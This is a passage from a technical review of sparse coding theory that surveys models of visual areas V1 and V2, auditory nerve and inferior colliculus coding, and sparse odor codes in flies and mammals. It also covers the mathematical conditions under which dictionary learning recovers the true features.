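Karklin and Lewicki (2009), in *Emergence of complex cell properties by learning to generalize in natural scenes*, dropped the fixed groups. In their model, a unit's activity does not add a pattern to the image. It changes the probability distribution from which the image comes. A patch is a sample from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix C, where

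log C = Σⱼ yⱼ Aⱼ

The yⱼ are the activities of the units, which have a sparse prior. Each learned matrix Aⱼ specifies along which image features unit j raises the variance and along which it lowers it. When all the activities are zero, C is the identity matrix, which describes an average whitened patch.

Suppose a patch has two dimensions, and a single unit multiplies the variance of the first by eʸ and that of the second by e⁻ʸ. With a penalty of |y|, the most probable activity maximizes

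−½(x₁²e⁻ʸ + x₂²eʸ) − |y|

The best y is ln 2, or about 0.69, for both (2, 0) and (−2, 0). It is about −0.69 for the patch (0, 2) and 0 for (1, 1). The unit therefore responds the same way to a pattern and its negative, as a complex cell does, and a different pattern can suppress it.

After training on natural images, many units were selective for orientation and insensitive to phase. Many also had suppressive features, such as other orientations or stimuli beside the preferred region, as complex cells do. In the model, these properties arise because patches of bark, for example, differ pixel by pixel but have similar covariances, so a code for the covariance generalizes across them. The model is also more flexible than a single multiplier for local contrast, since it can raise variance for one orientation and lower it for another.

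It is less clear how such a second layer should affect the first. In *Is Early Vision Optimized for Extracting Higher-order Dependencies?*, which describes an earlier hierarchical model, Karklin and Lewicki found that the first layer's filters changed considerably when they adapted to the second. But Simon Osindero, Max Welling and Geoffrey Hinton reported that in a related model, it made no difference whether the layers were learned together or in turn. If the change that Karklin and Lewicki found is general, the Gabor-like filters from a single-layer model are not quite the best filters for a deeper system.

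### Slow features

Time offers another route to invariance. As a branch drifts across a receptive field, the output of a linear filter swings between positive and negative, but the branch itself is still there. Peter Földiák and others suggested in the early 1990s that the visual system learns features that change slowly. Slow feature analysis, a later version of the idea, minimizes

⟨(dy/dt)²⟩

while holding the mean of the output y at 0 and its variance at 1, since a constant output would otherwise win. For a steadily drifting grating, the energy model's output never changes. Quadratic functions that vary slowly over natural image sequences do turn out to resemble complex cells, as do those learned from simulated retinal waves.

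Slowness is a possible alternative to sparseness even as an explanation of simple cells. Hurri and Hyvärinen searched for filters whose outputs are as coherent over time as possible, and obtained localized, oriented filters at several scales. A two-layer version, which also modeled dependencies between cells over time, learned to pool simple cells into complex ones. So more than one objective predicts complex cells, as is also true of simple cells.

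The two objectives can also conflict, because the coefficients of a large dictionary can change abruptly when an edge shifts slightly.

### The sparse manifold transform

*The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) addresses this conflict with a two-stage model. It treats the dictionary as samples from a continuous family. A Gabor-like element has a position (two numbers), an orientation and a scale, so it corresponds to a point on a smooth four-dimensional surface, or manifold. Ordinary sparse coding treats the elements as an unordered list. Topographic ICA arranges them on a grid chosen in advance, whereas the sparse manifold transform learns the arrangement from video.

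The first stage is sparse coding. The second multiplies the coefficients αₜ of each video frame by a matrix P, chosen to minimize the average of

‖Pαₜ − ½Pαₜ₋₁ − ½Pαₜ₊₁‖²

with uncorrelated outputs of variance 1. This asks each frame's output to lie halfway between those of its neighbors, so that a smooth change in the scene traces a straight line. Slow feature analysis penalizes speed, while this objective penalizes changes of speed or direction.

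Suppose three elements show the same edge at positions 1, 2 and 3. As the edge moves from position 1 to position 3, the code changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). A row of P with weights (1, 2, 3) maps these codes to 1, 2 and 3, so its output changes linearly with the edge's position. An edge halfway between the first two positions has the code (0.5, 0.5, 0) and gives 1.5.

That single row fails if the patch contains more than one edge. Edges at positions 1 and 3 give 4, and so does an edge of double strength at position 2. A second row with weights (1, 4, 9) distinguishes them, giving 10 and 8, but its output doesn't change at a constant rate as an edge moves. P therefore needs more rows than the manifold has dimensions, which makes its output somewhat less straight. In a demonstration with points on a disc, two rows were enough to locate one point, but Chen and colleagues used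 21 to recover four points approximately.

They then coded 20 × 20 patches of natural video with 4,000 elements and reduced the coefficients to 200 outputs. The coefficients varied erratically from frame to frame, but the outputs changed smoothly and still held enough information to reconstruct a good approximation of the video. Elements with similar columns in P were more alike in length and orientation than elements that were close in pixel values. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) illustrates the same separation with data on two intertwined spirals.

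When the transform was stacked, the second-layer elements were more often curved and included corners, textures and larger blobs. Chen and colleagues did not compare these elements with recorded cells. Their main contribution is the idea that a dictionary can break one continuous family into separate elements. This matters for other data too, since researchers have looked for curved families of features in network activations.

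### Corners and contours in V2

V2, the next visual area, receives much of its input from V1. The obvious model of V2, a second layer of sparse coding on the coefficients of the first, can't describe any image pattern that one layer couldn't, because both layers are linear. If the first dictionary gives I ≈ Φ₁a and the second gives a ≈ Φ₂b, then I ≈ Φ₁Φ₂b, and Φ₁Φ₂ is just a single dictionary. Also, most of what remains to be learned is in the magnitudes of the coefficients, as the bow tie shows.

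Successful models therefore put a nonlinearity between the layers. In *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005) applied ordinary ICA to the outputs of model complex cells tuned to different frequency bands. The learned features combined activity across bands at the same place and orientation. This pooling makes sense for edges, which contain many frequencies, and it predicts that V2 cells pool across frequency channels but stay tuned to orientation.

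Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, stacked two restricted Boltzmann machines and pushed each hidden unit toward low average activity. The first layer learned oriented edges, and the second learned long contours, corners and junctions. They found that the second layer's responses to corners matched well with recordings by Minami Ito and Hidehiko Komatsu, who had shown monkeys angles made of two line segments. A later stack based on K-means also reproduced some V2 properties, so, as in V1, a match is weak evidence for any particular algorithm.

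Haruo Hosoya and Aapo Hyvärinen made a broader comparison in 2015. They fed natural images through a fixed model of V1 complex cells, used PCA to keep only the strongest components of its output, and trained a sparse coding layer on those. Some units combined similar orientations along a contour, and others combined different orientations that met at a corner. The model agreed with three sets of macaque recordings, which measured how V2 cells combine local orientations, how they respond to angles, and how their responses fall when a stimulus grows too long (end-stopping) or too wide.

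That is a better test than resemblance to a corner, because the three experiments measured different things. Still, much depends on the fixed V1 stage, since changing how model V1 cells normalize one another markedly changes the statistics that V2 would receive. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) finds no consensus on which model best explains V2, whose receptive fields remain poorly understood.

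### Responses to texture

V2 and V1 cells respond similarly to many artificial stimuli, so gratings and angles are poor for telling the areas apart, and textures work better. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* explains how to synthesize them from photographs. The method is to measure the outputs of model simple and complex cells on a photograph of gravel, for example, and then adjust white noise until it has the same statistics. Matching only the power spectrum produces cloudy noise, but also matching the correlations between the outputs of different filters often makes the image look much more like gravel.

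In 2013, Jeremy Freeman and colleagues found that most V2 cells responded more strongly to naturalistic texture than to noise with the same spectrum, while V1 cells showed little or no preference. The usual measure of this preference is the difference between the two responses divided by their sum, so 12 spikes for texture and 8 for noise give an index of 0.2. According to *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, the preference is present from the start of V2's response but appears later in V1's, which suggests that V1 inherits it through feedback.

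A second layer on top of V1 seems to be enough to produce a preference for textures. The model V2 cells in that study were weighted sums of V1 inputs, and they too preferred textures, on average more strongly than the recorded cells did. In *A Two-Layer Model Explains Higher-Order Feature Selectivity of V2 Neurons*, Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues (2022) fitted a two-layer network to V2 cells in two awake macaques, using only overlapping patches of grating. The fitted models then predicted how single cells would respond to textures. The networks used a sparse combination of V1-like outputs, in the sense that each V2 cell draws on few inputs, not that few V2 cells are active.

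These models explain how V2 could respond to texture, but not why it would learn to. Karklin and Lewicki's model offers a possible reason, since it describes a region by its statistics. Those statistics are roughly the same everywhere in matched noise but change from stone to gap in gravel, so the model's units should distinguish gravel from noise. More recently, Ferenc Csikor, Gergő Orbán and colleagues trained a hierarchical variational autoencoder on natural images. This type of network learns a generative model and its inference together. Its second level became sensitive to texture statistics without labels, and feedback from that level influenced the first. This is probably the most direct support for a generative account of V2, though the result depends as much on the hierarchy as on sparseness.

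Sparseness may still play a part. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* (2017) found that, across several supervised and unsupervised networks, the preference for naturalistic texture correlated with sparse firing in the higher layers and not with the training method. But the preference could cause the sparse firing, because a unit tuned to rare combinations will be silent most of the time. And the macaque recordings mentioned earlier showed no increase in lifetime sparseness after V1.

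### Sparse stacks and task-trained networks

Sparseness alone has not extended the theory past V1. ISA needs groups, the sparse manifold transform needs video, and Hosoya and Hyvärinen's model needs a ready-made complex-cell stage. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* reports edges, object parts and whole objects in successive layers, but with a pooling rule that lets higher units cover larger areas. One can defend these additions, in the spirit of Barlow's program, as ways to model the dependencies that the layer below leaves behind. But the program doesn't specify which dependencies to remove, which to represent and which to ignore.

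In networks trained on a task, the task determines this choice. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognized objects better also predicted neurons in inferotemporal cortex better. Their best network accounted for about half of the explainable variance in both inferotemporal cortex and V4. Stacked sparse coding models have no comparable results in those areas. However, the tests differ, because Yamins and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of network units to each neuron, while the V2 studies mostly compared distributions of tuning without fitting.

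The advantage does not depend on labels. Chengxu Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image, and different outputs for different images, predicted several visual areas at least as well as supervised networks. For V2, training one layer at a time may work better still. Nikhil Parthasarathy, Olivier Hénaff and Eero Simoncelli trained a two-stage model this way in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2024), and it matched V2 better than networks of the same architecture trained end to end. Its objective made the outputs similar for slightly deformed copies of a patch and uncorrelated across patches. This objective is close to slowness combined with redundancy reduction and has no sparsity penalty.

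## Does the theory fit sounds and odors?

If sparse coding reflects a general principle, it should also work for senses other than vision. Hearing allows a close comparison. The cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, splits sound into frequency bands, and each fiber of the auditory nerve carries one band to the brain. Researchers can learn a dictionary from sound recordings and compare its elements with the tuning of these fibers.

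### Filters for the auditory nerve

A filter cannot be precise in both frequency and time. Very roughly, a filter with a bandwidth of 100 hertz has to last about 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform of short blocks of sound uses the same bandwidth at every frequency. In a wavelet transform, the bandwidth grows in proportion to the center frequency, so filters for high frequencies are shorter in time and cover a wider range of frequencies.

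In 2002, Michael Lewicki applied ICA to short segments of sound and found that the filters it learned depended on the kind of sound. Animal vocalizations, which contain sustained tones, produced filters like those of a Fourier transform. Environmental sounds, which include brief events such as a cracking twig, produced filters like wavelets. Neither kind of sound alone produced filters whose bandwidths changed with frequency as they do in the auditory nerve, but a combination of the two did. Filters trained on speech alone also matched the tuning of the cat's auditory nerve well.

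ICA needs inputs of a fixed length, so Lewicki had to cut the sound into blocks. A block boundary can split a click in two, and a click that comes early in one block and late in another needs two different filters. Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, avoided blocks by letting each dictionary element, or kernel, start at any moment:

x(t) = Σₘ Σᵢ sᵢᵐ φₘ(t − τᵢᵐ) + ε(t)

Here x(t) is the sound pressure, φₘ is the m-th kernel, and ε(t) is noise. The i-th use of kernel m has a time τᵢᵐ and a strength sᵢᵐ. Smith and Lewicki call each use a spike, but they interpret it as the activity of a local group of nerve fibers, because real spikes do not vary in strength.

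They found the spikes with matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the kernel and time that best match the sound, subtracts that contribution, and repeats the search on what is left, the residual, until the best match falls below a threshold. For the two-pixel image (1, 1) from earlier, it would pick the third element with a coefficient of 1.414 and stop. It never revises a choice, so it may miss the sparsest code. They then used the residual to update the kernels, as in the 1996 model, but only at the times when each kernel was active. The kernels can also grow or shrink in length.

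In an earlier conference paper, *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, Smith and Lewicki trained 30 kernels on recorded sentences. The kernels became sine waves that start abruptly and fade gradually. Smith and Lewicki compared them with filters that other researchers had measured in cats by reverse correlation, which plays noise to the animal and averages the sound that precedes each spike. For 25 of the 30 kernels, the correlation with a cat filter was above 0.8, and for the other five it was at least 0.5. They chose the closest filter for each kernel and aligned the two by hand, which makes high correlations more likely. The relation between bandwidth and center frequency across all the kernels, a stricter test, also matched the cat data.

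The code was efficient at low and medium precision. At 10 to 20 kilobits per second, it reproduced speech with about twice the fidelity of a Fourier or wavelet code. Above 60 kilobits per second, the Fourier and wavelet codes did much better, perhaps because the kernels had not adapted to very faint sounds.

### The choice of sounds

As with images, the most efficient code for sounds depends on which sounds it has to describe. DeWeese and Zador (2006), in *Efficiency measures*, compare this to describing instruments with a vocabulary of only four words, where "guitar" would be useful for a rock band but not for an orchestra. A researcher therefore has to decide which sounds shaped the auditory nerve before predicting how it encodes sound.

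Smith and Lewicki (2006) assumed three classes of sound: mammalian vocalizations, brief environmental sounds such as crunching leaves, and ambient sounds such as rain. Neither vocalizations alone nor environmental sounds alone matched the auditory nerve. The best match came from a particular combination, and choosing the proportions of three classes means setting two free parameters, so the agreement is partly a fit to the data. Zhang (2018), in lecture slides on the paper, points out that nobody knows the exact composition of the natural acoustic environment, and that common sounds may matter little if an animal has no need to respond to them. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone had first measured how often cats or their ancestors heard each class.

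Speech needs no such adjustment, and it matched the nerve just as well. But cochleas are much older than speech, so it's more likely that speech evolved to suit the ear. Lewicki had analyzed only American English, but Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, extended the analysis to 14 languages with similar results. These results support the idea that speech makes good use of the ear, but don't show that the ear evolved to be efficient.

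Efficient coding may also explain some nonlinear behavior of the auditory nerve. Schwartz and Simoncelli fitted their normalization model to natural sounds as well as images, and it described how typical fibers in the nerve respond.

### A match in the wrong direction

In *Statistical learning models of sensory processing and implications of biological constraints*, Dodds (2018) found a problem with the comparison of shapes. Physiologists usually report a fiber's filter as an impulse response, which is the output over time after a single click. But the sound that best drives a linear filter is its impulse response reversed in time.

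Suppose a click produces the outputs 3, 2, 1. The sound 1, 2, 3 then produces a peak output of 14, because its loudest part arrives last and adds to the fading outputs from the earlier parts. The sound 3, 2, 1 has the same power but produces a peak of 12.

A kernel in the model describes a sound, so it should be compared with the sound that drives the fiber best. Cat impulse responses start abruptly and fade gradually, like the kernels, so the fibers should respond best to sounds that build up gradually and stop abruptly. Dodds concludes that the model predicts the time-reverse of the nerve data. The bandwidths still match, because reversing a filter in time does not change which frequencies it passes.

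Dodds suggests that the model gets the direction wrong because matching pursuit searches the whole recording, including parts that an ear would not have heard yet. His alternative algorithm moves forward through the sound and at each moment uses only what has already arrived. The kernels it learned from speech build up slowly and end quickly, which matches the nerve data. But their bandwidths no longer followed the pattern of the original model, and he calls the results preliminary.

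He also found that the asymmetric shapes depend on limiting the number of spikes. When he penalized the sum of the absolute coefficients instead, most kernels were symmetric. The detailed shapes that made the original result striking therefore depend on the sparsity measure and the inference algorithm, so for now they are weaker evidence for the theory than the bandwidths are.

### Later stages of hearing

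Signals from the cochlea pass through several relays, including the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, before reaching the auditory cortex. Physiologists describe a neuron at these stages by its spectrotemporal receptive field, a map of which frequencies excite or suppress it and after what delay.

In *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012) trained dictionaries on spectrograms of speech, which show the power at each frequency over time. They cut the spectrograms into 216-millisecond segments, kept the first 200 principal components, and found the coefficients with the LCA. The dictionaries had between half and four times as many elements as components.

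Some elements captured familiar features of speech sounds, including harmonic stacks (regularly spaced frequencies, as in a sung vowel), sudden onsets across many frequencies, and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract). Others were checkerboards of excitation and suppression, similar to receptive fields that physiologists had recorded in the inferior colliculus. The model's elements also showed the same tradeoff between precision in frequency and precision in time as the recorded cells.

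As in vision, larger dictionaries contained more varied shapes. A half-complete dictionary trained on a model of the cochlea's output had mostly smooth, simple elements, much like those in an earlier study by David Klein and colleagues. Carlson and colleagues take this as a sign that overcompleteness is important in these areas. But training on spectrograms gave richer dictionaries than training on the cochlear model, even though the cochlear model was meant to be more realistic. Training also readily produced harmonic stacks, which are apparently rare in the colliculus, thalamus and cortex, though common in an earlier relay.

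Speech also differs from images in ways that affect the learned code. Dodds and DeWeese (2019), in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, prepared speech and images in nearly the same way and trained the same model on each. The coefficients of different image elements had similar distributions, symmetric and roughly double-exponential, whereas some speech elements were much sparser than others and many had asymmetric distributions. A voice often adds power at regularly spaced frequencies, but almost no sound is a broad noise with regular gaps in frequency, and sounds tend to start suddenly and fade slowly.

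SAILnet, a model of how neurons could learn features using only the signals available at each synapse, learned much the same features from images as conventional sparse coding did, but different ones from speech. Its success as a model of V1 may therefore depend on the statistics of images, and a circuit that works for vision may not work for hearing.

Direct measurements in the auditory cortex show sparse activity. In 2008, Tomáš Hromádka, Michael DeWeese and Anthony Zador recorded from awake rats by attaching a glass electrode to one cell at a time. This method detects cells whether or not they fire, so it avoids the usual bias toward active ones. At any instant, fewer than 5 percent of the neurons typically fired above 20 spikes per second.

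That criterion is a fixed rate, so adding stimuli does not make cells look more selective, as it does under the half-maximum criterion in the macaque study. But the stimuli included tones and bursts of noise as well as natural sounds, so the figure is weak evidence about adaptation to natural sounds. It also does not show whether the cells compete to explain a sound.

### The fly's circuit for odors

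The fruit fly's olfactory system also produces a sparse code, and anatomists have mapped its circuit in great detail. Sensory neurons with the same odor receptor send their signals to the same cluster of synapses, which gives about 50 input channels. Projection neurons carry these signals to roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, in a center for learning called the mushroom body. A typical Kenyon cell receives about seven inputs and fires only when several of them are active together. One large neuron on each side, called APL, receives input from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them all. A given odor activates only about 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells.

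There are about 100 million ways to choose seven channels from 50, so 2,000 cells sample very few of these combinations. In 2013, Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found no sign that the inputs to one cell were related. The connections are largely random, but in a later reconstruction from electron microscope images, some channels that respond to food odors connected to the same cells more often than chance predicts.

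In 2002, Javier Perez-Orive and colleagues had shown how such a circuit makes activity sparse in locusts. A typical projection neuron responded to more than half of the odors they tested, while a typical Kenyon cell responded to about one in ten, usually with only a few spikes. Projection neurons tend to fire in synchrony, 20 to 30 times per second, and inhibition cuts off each wave of excitation soon after it arrives. A Kenyon cell therefore fires only if enough inputs arrive within a few milliseconds. When the team blocked inhibition in the mushroom body, Kenyon cells became less selective. Researchers later traced much of the inhibition to a single giant neuron, similar to the fly's APL.

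Homann and colleagues list several mechanisms that can produce a sparse code, including this detection of coincident inputs, firing thresholds, adaptation and inhibition between neighboring neurons. All of them need tuning, because a code that is too sparse carries very little information.

### Separation without a fitted dictionary

In a simplified model of random connections, each Kenyon cell adds up its inputs using random Gaussian weights with mean zero, and the cells with the largest sums fire. The table shows what fraction of the cells that fire for one odor also fire for another. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two input patterns.

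| Similarity of the inputs | Shared cells if 50% are active | Shared cells if 5% are active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 64% |

The sparse code reduces the overlap between the sets of cells that respond to different odors, although the weights contain no information about odors. This makes memories more specific. When a fly learns that an odor predicts a shock, the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to the output neurons change. If another odor activates mostly the same cells, the memory will affect the fly's response to that odor too.

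In 2014, Andrew Lin and colleagues tested this in flies by blocking the feedback loop between the Kenyon cells and APL. More Kenyon cells then responded to each odor, and the responses to different odors became more alike. The flies could no longer learn to distinguish similar odors but could still learn to distinguish dissimilar ones, so the block had not simply damaged their sense of smell or their ability to learn. This is better evidence that sparseness is useful than any of the recordings from V1, because the experimenters changed the code and measured behavior. However, the block made responses both less sparse and more correlated across odors, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

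The inhibition in this circuit works differently from competition in the LCA. Suppose an input consists of element A with strength 1 and an unrelated element B with strength 0.6. The dictionary also contains a near-copy of A that overlaps A by 0.95 and does not overlap B. The table compares sparse inference using a penalty of 0.1 to global inhibition that subtracts 0.7 from every match.

| | A | Near-copy of A | B |
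|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the input | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| After sparse inference | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After global inhibition | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both methods leave two units active. Sparse inference finds the input's two components, but global inhibition keeps one component and its copy and loses the other component. Global inhibition cannot explain anything away because it is uniform and ignores which units overlap.

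The auditory models learn a dictionary whose elements add up to the sound, so an element may correspond to something that produced it, such as a vowel or a cracking twig. A Kenyon cell with random inputs can't be interpreted this way. It can reliably mark a particular odor without representing any of the odor's ingredients, because the fly learns what the odor means at the next synapse. Sparse activity can therefore help an animal separate and remember inputs without recovering their causes.

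Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 2014 that random expansion also amplifies noise, and that the problem grows as the code becomes sparser. The table of shared cells illustrates this if the two inputs are two encounters with the same odor. If noise reduces their similarity to 0.9, only 64 percent of the active cells are the same the second time when 5 percent of cells are active, compared with 86 percent when half are active. Connections that reflect how the inputs cluster do better, so fitting the code to the signals can be an advantage even for memory.

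### Smell in mammals

The mammalian piriform cortex has a similar layout. Mice have about 1,000 types of odor receptor, and the axons that carry the receptors' signals from the olfactory bulb spread widely over the cortex with little apparent order. Dan Stettler and Richard Axel reported in 2009 that an odor activates 3 to 15 percent of a mouse's piriform neurons, which are scattered across the cortex. In the same year, Cindy Poo and Jeffry Isaacson found that about 10 percent of the cells they recorded in rats fired in response to a given odor, while most odors triggered widespread inhibition.

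The piriform cortex differs from a purely random expansion because it has many excitatory connections between its own neurons, and these can change with experience. In 2020, Stan Pashkovski and colleagues found that chemically related odors produce related patterns of activity there, and that repeated exposure to two odors together makes their patterns more similar. Some sparse inference may also happen earlier, in the olfactory bulb. Alexei Koulakov and Dmitry Rinberg proposed in 2011 that inhibitory cells in the bulb represent the odor, while its output neurons transmit only what that representation does not account for, much as in predictive coding. If they are right, the mammalian olfactory system combines a code fitted to its input with a largely random expansion.

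## When does sparsity recover the true features?

Many people who use sparse coding hope that the learned elements will correspond to whatever produced the data, which is more than the separation that the fly's random connections provide. This involves two problems. One is finding the right coefficients for an image when the dictionary is known. The other is finding the dictionary itself, which is harder because the coefficients are also unknown.

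### Codes for a known dictionary

An image has infinitely many exact codes in an overcomplete dictionary. If a code with only a few nonzero coefficients produced the image, is any other code equally sparse?

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, studied this question using the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of elements. If a code has fewer nonzero coefficients than half the spark, every other exact code for the same image has more nonzero coefficients. This is because the difference between two different exact codes for the same image gives a blank image, so it must have at least as many nonzero coefficients as the spark. The two codes together have at least that many, so if one has fewer than half, the other has more than half.

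Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, because it means searching through subsets of elements. The coherence μ is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between two different elements of length 1. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a code is certain to be the sparsest if its number of active elements k satisfies

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the two-pixel dictionary with the elements (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, any two elements are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. The coherence is 0.71, which gives a limit of 1.21. Both conditions therefore guarantee uniqueness only for codes with one active element. Codes with two active elements are not unique. For example, the image (2, 1) has three such codes: (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1.41) and (0, −1, 2.83).

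The coherence and spark conditions differ more for larger dictionaries. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a lower limit on coherence. For 500 elements in 100 dimensions, the limit is about 0.09, so the coherence condition covers at most 6 active elements. A random dictionary of that size has a spark of 101, so the spark condition covers up to 50. In the experiments of Olshausen and colleagues, a dictionary of similar size needed about 25 active elements to describe a patch well. Learned dictionaries also contain many similar elements, which raise coherence, and at a coherence of 0.9 the coherence condition covers only one active element. But this condition is a worst-case guarantee, so denser codes may still be recoverable.

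The sparsest code can be hard to find even when it is unique, because no known method is fast for every dictionary. Two practical methods are orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds dictionary elements one at a time and refits all the chosen coefficients after each addition, and basis pursuit, which picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among those that reproduce the input exactly. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that both methods find the sparsest code whenever k is below the coherence limit.

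The proof for orthogonal matching pursuit shows where the limit comes from. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient. The match between the element with this coefficient and the image is at least c(1 − (k − 1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 active elements can cancel at most cμ. The match between any element outside the code and the image is at most ckμ. The algorithm therefore picks a correct element first if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. The same argument applies to each later step.

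These results concern the sparsest code, which may not be the code that produced the image. For example, if the code (1, 1, 0) in the two-pixel dictionary produced the image (1, 1), the unique sparsest code for that image is still (0, 0, 1.41).

### From fixed dictionaries to learned ones

Engineers first used sparse codes with dictionaries designed by hand. The JPEG image format uses cosine waves, and its successor JPEG-2000 uses wavelets, which describe many images with fewer large coefficients. Sinusoids suit sustained tones and wavelets suit edges, so a signal with both tones and edges calls for a dictionary that combines them. Such a dictionary is overcomplete, so encoding a signal requires a method for choosing among its elements. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced one such method, matching pursuit, in 1993, though statisticians had used a similar procedure, forward stepwise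 regression, since at least the 1960s. Scott Chen, Donoho and Michael Saunders developed another method, basis pursuit, later in the 1990s.

*K-SVD*, by Aharon, Elad and colleagues, presents an algorithm that learns the elements of an overcomplete dictionary from examples. Like the 1996 algorithm, it alternates between finding codes and changing the dictionary, but it updates one element at a time. To update an element, it takes the images that use that element and subtracts the contributions of the other elements. It then finds the pattern and coefficients that together best fit what remains. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, solves this step exactly, so the algorithm needs no learning rate.

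Aharon and colleagues list several applications, including compression and feature extraction. A dictionary is good for compression if it describes images accurately with few numbers, even if its elements don't correspond to real causes. Feature extraction is more demanding if the goal is to find those causes, because then it matters whether a different dictionary would describe the data equally well.

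### When the data determine the dictionary

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that ICA with a complete dictionary can recover independent sources from a noise-free linear mixture, up to order and scale, if at most one source is Gaussian. The sources need not be sparse, since any other departure from a Gaussian also works. For example, suppose two independent sources have equal variance and double-exponential distributions, which have a kurtosis of 6. The output of a filter that isolates one source also has a kurtosis of 6, while the output of one that mixes them equally has a kurtosis of 4.5, so kurtosis can be used to tell the sources from their mixtures. If both sources are Gaussian instead, every mixture has a kurtosis of 3, and the joint distribution is the same after any rotation, so no amount of data can reveal the original directions.

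*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a uniqueness result for overcomplete dictionaries that doesn't require independent coefficients. It assumes that every image is an exact sum of at most k elements, that any 2k elements of the true dictionary are linearly independent, and that every possible set of k elements generates enough images with suitably varied coefficients. Under these assumptions, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the images using at most k elements each must match the true one, up to order and scale.

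The reason is geometric. Suppose each image uses two elements. Images that use elements 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and images that use elements 1 and 3 lie in another. These planes meet only along the line through element 1. Any other dictionary must span the same planes with its own pairs of elements, so it must also have an element on that line.

This can take an enormous number of images. With randomly drawn coefficients, k + 1 images for each set of k elements are enough. If each image used 10 of 192 elements, that would be about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ images. By comparison, Olshausen and Field's 1996 dictionary of 192 elements settled after 400,000 patches. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data than they estimated.

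Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data and showed that not every combination of elements has to occur. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered elements is at most proportional to it. For each element, the required combinations that include it must have no other element in common. For example, one can arrange 64 elements in an 8 × 8 grid and use only the 16 rows and columns as combinations, out of about 4.4 billion possible sets of eight. Each element is then the only one shared by its row and its column. The proof still requires a very large number of images for each combination.

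These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The theorems also do not establish whether a learning algorithm will find a dictionary that fits the data. The objective function in dictionary learning usually has many local minima, and an algorithm can stop at a poor one.

### Tests with a known answer

Olshausen and Field tested their 1996 algorithm on artificial images built from known elements. In the first set, each pixel was active independently, with exponentially distributed strengths. In the second, gratings replaced the pixels. The third set consisted of sparse sums of non-orthogonal Gabor functions. Starting from random patterns, the algorithm recovered the elements in all three cases.

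The pixel test shows that sparsity can identify features that PCA cannot. The pixels are independent and have equal variance, so the variance is the same in every direction and PCA could not have singled them out. The Gabor test is harder because the algorithm couldn't rely on the elements being at right angles to each other.

In all three tests, each image was a linear sum of elements from a fixed list, with sparse and independent coefficients, as the model assumes. The penalty didn't have to match the distribution of the coefficients exactly, since Olshausen and Field got the same results with other penalties. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can find sparse structure of this form when it exists, but not that natural images have this structure.

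### How recovery fails

Suppose that two causes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), always occur together with equal strength. Every image is then a multiple of (1, 1), and the sparsest description merges the two causes into one element, (1, 1)/√2. A better algorithm couldn't separate them, because a single cause could produce the same images. If the two causes always occur together but their strengths vary separately, the images fill part of a plane. Minimizing the number of active elements then identifies the plane but not the two causes' directions within it, although ICA may find them if the strengths are independent and not Gaussian.

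Merging can happen even when the causes sometimes occur separately. The table shows how many active elements are needed to represent three kinds of image with each of two dictionaries.

| Image | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| First cause alone | 1 | 1 |
| Second cause alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both causes | 2 | 1 |

Representing an image takes one element if the dictionary contains its direction and two if it does not. The sparsest two-element dictionary therefore contains the directions of the two most common kinds of image. If each cause occurs alone equally often, that dictionary includes a merged element when the causes occur together in more than a third of the images.

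With a third element for images that contain both causes, every image could be coded with one active element. This is sparser than the true description, which uses two elements when both causes are present. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate element for every image, and each code would still have only one active element. Sparsity alone therefore can't determine the size of the dictionary.

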